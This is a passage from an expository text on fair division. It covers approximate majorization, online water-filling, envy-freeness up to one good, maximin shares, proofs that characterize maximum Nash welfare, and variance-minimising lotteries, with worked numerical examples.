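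Goel and Meyerson's theorem is that this condition holds exactly when

h(x) ≥ h(y)/α

for every feasible y and every welfare function h that is symmetric, non-decreasing, concave and never negative.

One direction is immediate, because the sum of the k smallest values is itself such a function. For the other direction, suppose x meets the condition. Shrinking every entry of y by the factor α gives y/α, and the k worst-off agents in x have at least as much as the k worst-off in y/α, for every k. Every symmetric, non-decreasing and concave function therefore ranks x at least as high as y/α. Since y/α is a mixture of y and the zero vector, concavity gives

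h(y/α) ≥ h(y)/α + (1 − 1/α)h(0) ≥ h(y)/α.

The last step requires h(0) not to be negative.

In the example with the house and the football, the largest possible sums of the one, two and three smallest values are 9, 21 and 42. The leximin allocation has sums of 9, 19 and 39, so it is within a factor of 21/19, or about 1.11, of all three maximums. The allocation with values of 6, 15 and 20 is only within a factor of 1.5, because its smallest value is 6 instead of 9. The allocation with the largest total isn't within any factor, because its smallest value is 0.

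Leximin doesn't always come closest to satisfying all the criteria. In the example where goods are worth 1 to agent 1 and 3 to agent 2, the leximin vector (3, 3) has half the largest possible total, so its factor is 2. The Nash vector (2, 6) has two thirds of the largest possible minimum and two thirds of the largest possible total, so its factor is 1.5.

For mixed goods worth 0 or 1, the proximity theorem gives a bound. Suppose every agent would get at least m if all the goods were divisible, where m is a whole number of at least 1. Rounding an agent's value down leaves at least m/(m + 1) of it. The optimum for any convex criterion is therefore within a factor of (m + 1)/m, which is 1.1 if m is 10, and so is the optimum that treats every good as indivisible. So although finding an exact optimum is NP-hard, a fast method can come close when agents receive many goods.

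Approximate majorization protects the worst-off agents but does little to limit how much the best-off have. Suppose 100 agents could have 1 each, but 99 of them have 1/2 and the last has 50.5. This vector is within a factor of 2, but its sum of squares is 2,575 instead of 100. The theorem doesn't apply directly to the sum of logarithms, which can be negative, but it does apply to the geometric mean, which ranks positive vectors in the same order.

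### How small the factor can be

If the feasible set is convex, it contains a vector whose sum of the k smallest values is at least 1/n of the largest possible sum for every k, where n is the number of agents. One such vector is the average of n vectors, where the kth vector maximizes the sum of the k smallest values. The average meets the bound because the sum of the k smallest values is a concave function.

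We often need fewer vectors. The average of the k smallest values can't fall as k increases, so a vector that is best for one k is within a factor of 2 of the best for every larger k whose best average is at most twice as high. If the best overall average is R times the largest possible minimum, about log₂ R + 1 vectors are enough, giving a factor of about 2(log₂ R + 1). Bai and colleagues attribute both kinds of bound, one in terms of n and the other in terms of the logarithm of R, to Goel and Meyerson.

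The set must be convex here. If item 2 were worth 100 to Charlie instead of 2.9, the only allocation that gives everyone something would still total 3.1, while the largest total would be 102. No allocation would then be within a factor of less than 32.

Lotteries make the set of expected values convex and can help a great deal. With the original values, the allocation worth 2, 1 and 0.1 is within a factor of 1.82 of every other single allocation. A lottery could instead select a utilitarian-optimal allocation 70% of the time and this one otherwise, treating Alice and Bob alike. The expected values are then 1.15 each for Alice and Bob and 2.06 for Charlie. This lottery is within a factor of about 1.12 of every other lottery, but the guarantee applies only to expected values.

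Finding the best sums is a linear programme if linear constraints describe the feasible set. To find the largest sum of the k smallest values, we choose a feasible vector z and a number M to maximise

Σ min(zᵢ, M) − (n − k)M.

Each of the n − k largest values contributes at most M, so this never exceeds the sum of the k smallest values. It equals that sum when M is the kth smallest value. For (9, 10, 20) and k = 2, setting M to 10 gives 9 + 10 + 10 − 10 = 19.

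Some problems have much better bounds than n. In *Majorized Bayesian Persuasion and Fair Selection*, Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues (2024) study a decision maker who always selects the candidate with the highest expected quality. An intermediary knows the true qualities and chooses how much to reveal. If the intermediary reveals nothing, the same candidate always wins, but revealing everything can exclude candidates who are only slightly worse. Their policy gives different qualities the same signal, so candidates tie more often and a fair rule can break the ties. If the highest quality is V times the lowest, the policy is within a factor proportional to log V, assuming the decision maker tolerates small differences in expected quality. They also prove that no policy can achieve a factor of (log log V)/3, so no constant factor works for every V.

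Bai and colleagues extend the logarithmic bound to dividing a resource, such as research funding, when there are caps on what groups of institutions can receive together. The caps must be submodular, meaning that adding an institution to a group never raises the cap by more than adding it to a smaller group within it. If the intermediary reveals every quality, the possible vectors of expected values form a base-polyhedron, so one of them is best by every standard. Bai and colleagues also give an example without submodular caps in which the factor must grow in proportion to the number of agents, even though everyone knows all the qualities. The general bound of n therefore can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

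Approximate majorization can also bound the loss from a fairness requirement. In *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods Among Strategic Agents*, Barman, Ghalme and colleagues (2019) consider goods such as advertising slots. Bidders agree on the relative values of these goods, but some value all of them more highly than others do. The fairness requirement is that nobody would prefer another's bundle once some single good is removed from it. For any two divisions that meet this requirement and for every k, the k most valuable bundles in one are together worth at least half as much as the k most valuable in the other.

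This is because each bundle is worth at most the smallest bundle plus one good. The k largest bundles in the first division are therefore worth at most k times its smallest bundle plus k single goods. In the second division, the k largest bundles are worth at least k times the average bundle, and at least as much as any k goods. So giving larger bundles to higher bidders always achieves at least half the largest total that the requirement allows.

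### Goods that arrive one at a time

An allocation can also fall short because goods arrive one at a time and each must go to someone before the next appears. In their paper on water-filling, the rule for divisible goods that favours the eligible agents with the least so far, Banerjee and colleagues give an example with four agents and five arrivals:

| Amount | Eligible agents | Values after water-filling |
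|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 and 4 | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| 5 | 1, 2 and 3 | (2, 2, 2, 1) |
| 2 | 3 | (2, 2, 4, 1) |
| 1 | 2 and 4 | (2, 2, 4, 2) |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | (2, 2, 4, 4) |

With hindsight, everyone could have had 3. Agent 1 should have received more of the second arrival, because it was the only arrival agent 1 could use. Water-filling's smallest value is 2 instead of 3, so it is within a factor of 1.5 here.

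The worst sequences have a simple form. Everyone is eligible for the first good, and one agent drops out before each later arrival. With four agents and one unit per arrival, giving each unit to the agent about to drop out would lead to (1, 1, 1, 1). Water-filling splits each unit equally among those still eligible, which leads to about (0.25, 0.58, 1.08, 2.08). Banerjee and colleagues calculate how far water-filling can fall short by several standards when the amounts can vary:

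| Standard | Worst result relative to the best in hindsight | With four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest value | 1/n | 0.25 |
| Geometric mean | (n!)^(−1/n) | 0.45 |
| Total, counting each agent's value only up to a cap | Falls towards 1 − 1/e, or 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Largest value, to be minimised | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n | 2.08 |

Their formula for the worst case also implies that water-filling is always within a factor of n, as measured by approximate majorization. No other rule can guarantee a smaller factor, because water-filling's guarantee for the smallest value is the best possible.

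The proof that no deterministic rule does better than water-filling in the worst case doesn't depend on the choice of criterion. For any sequence of arrivals and any other rule, Banerjee and colleagues construct a second sequence. The other rule's result on the second sequence majorizes water-filling's result on the first, while the best result in hindsight is at least as equal on the second as on the first. The other rule therefore does no better on the second sequence than water-filling does on the first, even though the best possible result is at least as good.

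Deo-Campo Vuong proves a similar result for indivisible goods. The brick-laying rule gives each good to an eligible agent who has the least so far. If several goods arrive together, it assigns them to minimize the sum of squares. If later arrivals can depend on how the rule has assigned earlier goods, no other rule does better in the worst case by any Schur-convex criterion.

The result doesn't cover randomised rules when the arrivals are fixed in advance. Suppose two agents want the first good and only one of them wants the second. If brick-laying gives the first good to the agent who also wants the second, that agent gets both goods and the other gets nothing. Tossing a coin for the first good gives both agents something half the time, so on average 1.5 agents get a good. Water-filling avoids this problem when the goods are divisible, because splitting the first good equally gives each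 agent the same amount as the coin toss does on average.

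## What an optimum implies about envy and guaranteed shares

A convex criterion ranks allocations by how much each agent values their own bundle. Agents may also care whether someone else got a better bundle, or whether their own share is large enough. The value vector doesn't include how much agents value goods that others hold, so any guarantee about envy needs its own proof.

### Envy and fair shares

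With indivisible goods, it isn't always possible to avoid envy or to give every agent a proportional share, 1/n of what all the goods together are worth to them, since two agents may want the same single good. There are several weaker standards:

- An allocation is envy-free up to one good (EF1) if any agent's envy of another vanishes once some single good is removed from the other's bundle.
- EFk is the same standard with up to k goods removed.
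- An allocation is proportional up to k goods (PROPk) if every agent would reach 1/n of the total by receiving at most k more goods.
- An agent's maximin share is the most the agent could be sure of by dividing all the goods into n bundles and letting everyone else choose first.

With additive values, EFk implies PROPk. Let T be agent i's total value for the k best goods that other agents hold. If the allocation is EFk, i values each other bundle at most T more than its own. All the goods together are then worth at most n times the value of i's bundle plus (n − 1)T, so adding those k goods to i's bundle would bring it to at least 1/n of the total.

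The converse is false, because an allocation can be PROP1 without being EF1. Suppose three agents each want all six goods and receive 4, 1 and 1 of them. One more good would give either of the poorer agents 2, a third of the total, so the allocation is PROP1. It isn't EF1, because taking one good from the richest agent still leaves that agent with 3, while the others have 1 each.

These standards can be easy to meet. In the original example with six goods, A wants five, so A's maximin share is 1. B and C want two each, so their shares are 0. All eight efficient allocations meet these shares and are EF1, including (5, 1, 0), which every convex criterion ranks last or tied for last.

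### Why envy stops at one good when goods add zero or one

Under matroid rank valuations, an optimum for any convex criterion is EF1 as long as every bundle is clean, meaning it contains no useless goods. Benabbou and colleagues prove this using the fact that one agent can envy another by more than one good only if their utilities differ by at least 2. The same fact ensures that their exchange procedure stops.

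Write Aᵢ for agent i's bundle, and suppose i still envies j after the removal of any one good g from Aⱼ. Then

vᵢ(Aᵢ) < vᵢ(Aⱼ without g) ≤ |Aⱼ| − 1 = vⱼ(Aⱼ) − 1.

The second inequality holds because no good adds more than 1, and the last step because j's bundle is clean. The values are whole numbers, so j's value is at least 2 more than i's.

Some good in j's bundle must also add 1 to i's value. If none did, adding all of j's bundle to i's wouldn't raise i's value either, because goods never add more to a larger bundle, and so i wouldn't envy j. Moving the useful good from j to i is therefore an equalising transfer, so the original allocation wasn't optimal.

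The gap appears whenever the envied bundle contains a good whose removal does not end the envy. An optimum with clean bundles therefore meets a stronger standard, envy-freeness up to any good (EFX), under which removing any good from the envied bundle ends the envy. Babaioff and colleagues prove this for the Lorenz-dominating allocations that their rule selects.

An optimal allocation can fail EF1 when someone holds a good they have no use for. Suppose A and B both want a desk and a lamp. B can also use one of two identical refrigerators, but A wants neither. If A has the desk, the lamp and one refrigerator, and B has the other refrigerator, the value vector is (2, 1), which is optimal. But A's bundle is worth 3 to B, and still 2 after any one item is removed, so B envies A by more than one good. Removing A's refrigerator changes nobody's value and makes the allocation EF1.

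A similar argument covers agents who all have the same additive values, even if the goods differ widely in value. Every allocation that hands out all the goods then has the same total value. If i would still envy j after a good g of positive value was removed from j's bundle, the gap between the values of their bundles is larger than the value of g, so moving g from j to i is an equalising transfer. Different convex criteria may select different allocations, but in each of these, removing any one good of positive value from an envied agent's bundle ends the envy.

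### How much of the maximin share an optimum provides

If an agent counts the goods they want, the maximin share is the number of wanted goods divided by n, rounded down. Any EF1 allocation that hands out all the wanted goods provides this much. An agent with t wanted goods sees at most t + 1 in each other bundle, so the agent wants at most

t + (n − 1)(t + 1) = n(t + 1) − 1

goods in all. Dividing by n and rounding down gives no more than t. Barman and Verma (2020), in *Existence and Computation of Maximin Fair Allocations Under Matroid-Rank Valuations*, trace this result to Bouveret and Lemaître.

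Under other matroid rank valuations, an optimum can give an agent less than their maximin share. Suppose there are two desks, two lamps and two refrigerators. Agent 1 can use one item of each kind, and agent 2 wants both refrigerators and nothing else. Under every convex criterion, the optimum gives agent 2 both refrigerators and agent 1 a desk and a lamp, for a vector of (2, 2). But agent 1 could divide the six items into two complete sets, so agent 1's maximin share is 3. Agent 2's maximin share is 1. The allocation with vector (3, 1) has the same total and meets both shares, but every convex criterion ranks it lower.

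Every agent gets at least half of their maximin share. Babaioff and colleagues proved this for their rule, and a counting argument extends it to every optimum. Suppose there are n agents, and agent i has maximin share s and value t in an optimum with clean bundles. Then there are n separate bundles of s goods each that are clean for i, or ns goods in total.

- Goods held by agents with t + 2 or more add nothing to i's bundle, since otherwise an equalising transfer would be possible. Unassigned goods add nothing either, because the total is already as high as possible. Together with i's own goods, all of these are worth only t to i, so each of the n clean bundles contains at most t of them.
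- The other agents hold at most t + 1 goods each, or (n − 1)(t + 1) in total.

So ns is at most nt + (n − 1)(t + 1), which is less than n(2t + 1). Since s is a whole number, it is at most 2t.

Barman and Verma prove that there is always a utilitarian-optimal allocation that gives everyone their full maximin share, and they give a fast method for finding one. The method starts from any utilitarian-optimal allocation and swaps goods along chains of agents until everyone has their share. Avoiding waste is therefore compatible with full maximin shares, but minimising a convex criterion may not be. Someone who cares most about these shares has a reason to choose (3, 1) in the refrigerator example.

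### The axioms behind the common rule

For additive values of 0 or 1, Brandl and colleagues show that five requirements lead to the allocations that all convex criteria select, without mentioning inequality between agents' values:

- The allocation is EF1.
- The rule is strategyproof, meaning that no agent can gain by misreporting which goods they want.
- The rule is neutral, meaning that relabelling the goods doesn't change anyone's value.
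- The rule hands out every good that somebody wants and no others.
- If an agent stops wanting a good that they didn't receive, the allocation stays the same.

The last two requirements imply efficiency. Suppose the rule gave a wanted good to someone who doesn't want it. If everyone else stopped wanting it, the allocation would have to stay the same, so the rule would be giving out a good that nobody wants, which the requirements forbid.

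In the earlier example, where agent 1 wants the first four of eight goods and agent 2 wants the last six, EF1 and efficiency alone allow values of both (4, 4) and (2, 6). Adding strategyproofness and neutrality rules out (2, 6). Suppose agent 1 reported wanting all eight goods. Agent 1 would get the first two, which agent 2 doesn't want, and EF1 would require agent 1 to get at least two more. Call two of these extra goods p and q. An agent who wanted only the first two goods, p and q could then get a value of 4 by claiming to want everything, so strategyproofness requires the rule to give this agent 4 for an honest report. That problem is the original one with the goods relabeled, so by neutrality agent 1 must also get 4 in the original.

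Brandl and colleagues prove the result for any number of agents and show that dropping any one of the five requirements admits other rules. They also point out that the result gives no reason to prefer Nash welfare to leximin, since the two coincide here. The requirements don't include symmetry between agents because no rule of this kind can fully satisfy it. If two agents want the same good, only one gets it, even though Φ treats them alike.

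For additive welfarist rules, EF1 alone is enough to require strict concavity. Celine and colleagues consider two agents who both want the same 2k + 2 goods. EF1 requires an equal split, so a rule that maximises the sum of f over the agents must satisfy

2f(k + 1) > f(k) + f(k + 2).

This is the step test for strict concavity on whole numbers. Passing it for every k is provably also sufficient when goods are worth 0 or 1 and some allocation gives everyone a positive value.

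### Ten goods on two scales

With more general values, the choice of criterion also affects how much envy remains. Suppose two agents divide ten identical goods, each worth 1 to agent 1 and 4 to agent 2. If agent 1 gets k goods, the value vector is (k, 40 − 4k).

| Rule | Goods for agents 1 and 2 | Value vector | Removals needed to end envy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0 and 10 | (0, 40) | 10 |
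| Largest sum of square roots | 2 and 8 | (2, 32) | 6 |
| Maximum Nash welfare | 5 and 5 | (5, 20) | 0 |
| Leximin | 8 and 2 | (8, 8) | 6 |

Agent 1 is envious in the first two rows, and agent 2 is envious in the last. A convex criterion restricted to utilitarian-optimal allocations must select the first row.

The envy grows with the number of goods. With 1,000 goods, maximizing the sum of square roots would give agent 1 only 200, and ending the envy would require removing 600 goods. This rule therefore does not guarantee EFk for any fixed k.

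Eckart, Psomas and Verma (2024), in *On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores*, use values of 1 and 1 billion instead. Leximin then gives agent 1 nine of the ten goods, while maximum Nash welfare still splits them equally. Eckart et al. suggest that this is because Nash welfare is the only power mean that ignores the scale of each agent's values.

Whether an agent envies another depends only on how the agent values their two bundles relative to each other, so multiplying all of the agent's values by 4 doesn't affect it. When the goods are identical, EF1 requires a nearly equal split whatever the scales are. A rule that gives an agent more or fewer goods because its values are higher will therefore violate EF1 in some cases.

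This counts against the other rules only if envy is the right test. If the values are comparable and agent 2 gains four times as much from each good, then the 5 and 5 split produces 15 units less total value than the first row and leaves agent 1 worse off than leximin does.

### Why maximum Nash welfare limits envy

Caragiannis and colleagues proved that every maximum Nash welfare allocation is EF1 when values are additive. As Amanatidis and colleagues outline the proof, if one agent would still envy another no matter which single good was removed from the other's bundle, moving a good could raise the product of the agents' values.

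Suppose i envies j by more than one good. Among the goods in j's bundle that i values, choose the good g for which vⱼ(g)/vᵢ(g) is smallest, so that j gives up as little as possible for each unit that i gains. This ratio is at most the ratio for the whole bundle:

vⱼ(g)/vᵢ(g) ≤ vⱼ(Aⱼ)/vᵢ(Aⱼ).

Because the envy survives the removal of g, we also have

vᵢ(Aᵢ) + vᵢ(g) < vᵢ(Aⱼ).

Multiplying the two inequalities gives

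vⱼ(g)[vᵢ(Aᵢ) + vᵢ(g)] < vᵢ(g)vⱼ(Aⱼ),

which rearranges to

[vᵢ(Aᵢ) + vᵢ(g)][vⱼ(Aⱼ) − vⱼ(g)] > vᵢ(Aᵢ)vⱼ(Aⱼ).

So moving g to agent i raises the product. In the example with ten goods, moving one good from agent 2 to agent 1 changes (2, 32) to (3, 28). The first value rises by half and the second falls by an eighth, so the product rises from 64 to 84. The total falls by 3, so this isn't an equalising transfer. Nash welfare still rises because it depends on proportional gains and losses.

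If no allocation gives everyone a positive value, the guarantee depends on the two-step definition of the rule.

### Why no other welfare function gives the same guarantee

In *A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods*, Suksompong (2022) showed that the logarithm is essentially the only function f for which maximising the sum of f over the agents' utilities always gives an EF1 allocation. The proof needs only two agents and 2k + 1 goods.

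All but one of the goods are alike, each worth y to agent 1 and z to agent 2. The odd good is worth nothing to agent 1 and slightly less than z to agent 2, so the rule gives it to agent 2. EF1 then requires each agent to have exactly k ordinary goods. If agent 1 had only k − 1, agent 2 would have k + 1, and agent 1 would still envy agent 2 after the removal of one good. If agent 1 had k + 1, agent 2 would have k − 1 and the odd good, which together are worth slightly less than kz to agent 2. Agent 2 would still envy agent 1, whose goods would be worth kz to agent 2 even after one was removed.

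The rule therefore can't prefer to give agent 1 an extra ordinary good. Letting the value of the odd good approach z gives

f((k + 1)y) − f(ky) ≤ f((k + 1)z) − f(kz).

Since y and z can be any positive numbers, the reverse inequality holds too. Going from k goods to k + 1 must therefore add the same amount whatever each good is worth. Under the logarithm, going from one good to two always adds ln 2. Under the square root, it adds 0.41 if each good is worth 1 and 0.83 if each is worth 4. Suksompong proves that only functions of the form a ln x + b, with a positive, have this property for every k.

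The proof assumes that f is differentiable and that the rule adds up separate contributions. *Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Yuen and Suksompong, 2023) drops both assumptions and allows any welfare function of the whole value vector that is continuous and strictly increasing on positive values. If such a function always leads to EF1 allocations when everyone can have something, it must rank positive vectors by their product.

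Celine and colleagues show that, for additive rules, identical goods are enough to single out the logarithm. If each good is worth x to an agent, the agent's kth step is f((k + 1)x) − f(kx). EF1 requires any agent's kth step to exceed any other agent's next step, even if their values of x differ. The ranges of possible steps for different k therefore don't overlap, and their widths have a finite sum.

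The kth step for goods worth x equals steps 2k and 2k + 1 combined for goods worth x/2, since two half-value goods make up one full-value good. So the kth range is at most as wide as ranges 2k and 2k + 1 together. Repeating this gives ever later groups of ranges, each at least as wide in total as the kth. The sum of all the widths can be finite only if the kth range has zero width, so no step depends on x.

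The same conclusion holds if every good has one of two values, or if three or more agents all assign the same total value to the goods. Giving each agent an equal number of points therefore doesn't make other additive rules safe in groups of three or more.

### Exceptions for whole-number values

The argument about ever smaller goods fails if every value must be a whole number, which is common in practice. Spliddit, for example, asks users to divide 1,000 points in whole numbers. Montanari and colleagues proved that in this case harmonic welfare, which maximises the sum of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/z over the agents, also guarantees EF1. In the example with ten goods, the sum is 5.88 for the equal split, 5.86 if agent 1 has four goods and 5.83 if agent 1 has six.

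Another exception is the sum of ln(z + c), which is Nash welfare with an added constant. Celine and colleagues prove that it guarantees EF1 for identical goods with whole-number values exactly when c is between 0 and 1. The same range works when values are limited to two whole numbers.

The choice of unit still affects the allocation. With c equal to 1, the rule splits the ten goods equally. If we measure the same values in hundreds, so that a good is worth 0.01 to agent 1 and 0.04 to agent 2, the rule gives all ten to agent 2. At such small values, ln(z + 1) is almost a straight line, so the rule behaves like one that maximises the sum.

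Celine and colleagues also give a reason to consider these alternatives. Suppose ten agents divide ten goods. Agent 1 values only good 1, at 10. Every other agent i values only good i, at 1, and good i − 1, at 9. Maximum Nash welfare gives good i to agent i, because this is the only way to give everyone something they value. Agent 1 gets a value of 10 and each of the others gets 1, for a total of 19.

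Maximizing harmonic welfare leaves agent 2 with nothing and gives seven agents 9 each and two agents 10 each, a total of 83. This allocation is also EF1 and Pareto optimal. Maximizing Nash welfare gives up 64 units of value to raise agent 2 from 0 to 1. I think most people would prefer the harmonic allocation, unless they consider leaving someone with nothing unacceptable in itself.

### Weaker guarantees don't admit other rules

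*Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (Celine, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) proves that other welfare functions can't guarantee that envy stays within any fixed number of goods, even a hundred. For any number of agents and any k, if a welfare function is continuous and strictly increasing on positive values, and always leads to EFk allocations when everyone can have something, it must select the same allocations as maximum Nash welfare in those problems. The same is true for PROPk, even if all the goods are identical.

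The proof takes any positive vector x and nL identical goods, each worth xᵢ/L to agent i. An equal split gives everyone L goods and produces the vector x. Under PROPk, each agent gets at least L − k goods, so nobody can get more than L + (n − 1)k. The value of a fixed number of goods shrinks as L grows, so the values that the rule selects approach x.

The rule could have divided the goods in other proportions. With enough goods, it could come as close as it likes to any positive vector y for which

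y₁/x₁ + … + yₙ/xₙ = n.

The rule selects values close to x instead, so by continuity the welfare function f satisfies f(x) ≥ f(y). For example, if x is (5, 20), then (2, 32) and (8, 8) both meet the condition, since 2/5 + 32/20 = 8/5 + 8/20 = 2. Therefore f(5, 20) must be at least as large as f(2, 32) and f(8, 8).

If one entry of x rises by a small percentage and another falls by the same percentage, the new vector meets the condition, so welfare can't rise. Repeating this 100 times with changes of 0.693% multiplies the first entry by 1.995 and the second by 0.499. With more and smaller steps, the factors approach 2 and 1/2, so doubling one entry and halving another can't raise welfare. Reversing the changes from the new vector shows that this can't lower welfare either. The same argument works for any factor, so welfare depends only on the product of the entries.

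The theorem assumes neither symmetry nor concavity. It allows for welfare functions that favour agent 1 or rank unequal vectors higher, but the requirement about shares rules out any function that doesn't rank positive vectors by their product. Envy and fair shares thus lead to one member of the family of convex criteria without the transfer principle.

Leximin falls outside the theorem because no continuous function represents it, but the example with ten goods shows that it doesn't guarantee EF1 either. The theorem doesn't rule out the whole-number exceptions, since its proof requires goods of ever smaller value. It covers only rules that choose by the value vector, so other procedures can still guarantee EF1.

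### Normalised means and lotteries

Eckart and colleagues use one such procedure. They divide each agent's values by that agent's total value for all the goods, and then maximise a power mean of order p. In the example with ten goods, each good is then worth 1/10 to both agents, so every p below 1 gives an equal split. The rule isn't welfarist in the original values, because it also depends on how each agent values the goods that others receive.

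For divisible goods with additive values, these rules give proportional allocations whenever p is 0 or less. A short argument shows why. Let uₖ be the smallest normalised value at the optimum, and move a small fraction of everyone else's goods to agent k. This can't raise the objective, which implies

uₖᵖ⁻¹ ≤ u₁ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ.

When p is 0 or less, no term on the right exceeds uₖᵖ, so the right side is at most n·uₖᵖ. Dividing by uₖᵖ⁻¹ gives uₖ ≥ 1/n, so even the worst-off agent gets at least a proportional share. This guarantee fails for p above 0. Only p = 0, which is Nash welfare, also guarantees envy-freeness.

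For two agents and indivisible goods, maximising the normalised p-mean of utilities gives an EF1 allocation for every p ≤ 0. With three or more agents, maximising it for any p < 0 can give an allocation that fails even PROP1, so normalising doesn't make these criteria a full substitute for Nash welfare (p = 0).

Another idea is to hold a lottery and reduce how much each agent's result depends on luck. In *On Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness via Sum-of-Variances Minimization*, Babaioff and Grofman (2026) choose a lottery with the smallest sum of variances among those in which every agent expects at least 1/n of their value for all the goods. Each variance measures how one agent's value changes across the lottery's outcomes, not how values differ between agents.

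If all agents have the same additive values, each expects exactly 1/n of the same total, so the sum of their variances is the expected sum of the agents' squared values minus a constant. The lottery therefore uses only allocations with the lowest sum of squares, and these are EFX. They give each agent at least 4/7 of the maximin share. In a three-agent example by Babaioff and Grofman, one agent gets only 275/304 of that share.

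If values differ, the method can fail even with two agents and two goods. Suppose agent 1 values the goods at 9 and 1, and agent 2 values them at 6 and 4. If each agent always gets one good, the only lottery that gives both an expected value of at least 5 is a fair coin toss to decide who gets the first good. Agent 1 then gets a value of 9 or 1, with a variance of 16, and agent 2 gets 6 or 4, with a variance of 1.

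A different lottery has a lower sum of variances. With probability 5/6, agent 1 gets the first good and agent 2 the second. Otherwise agent 2 gets both. The expected values are 7.5 and 5, and the variances are 11.25 and 5, which add up to 16.25 instead of 17. Any lottery that minimises the sum must therefore sometimes give both goods to one agent. The agent left with nothing then gets less than their maximin share, which is positive, and would still envy the other agent if either good were removed.

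Babaioff and Grofman find the same failure when they minimise the largest variance or the sum of standard deviations. Maximum Nash welfare avoids it in this example without a lottery. It gives agent 1 the first good and agent 2 the second, for a product of 36, but agent 2 gets 4 out of 10, which is less than a proportional share.
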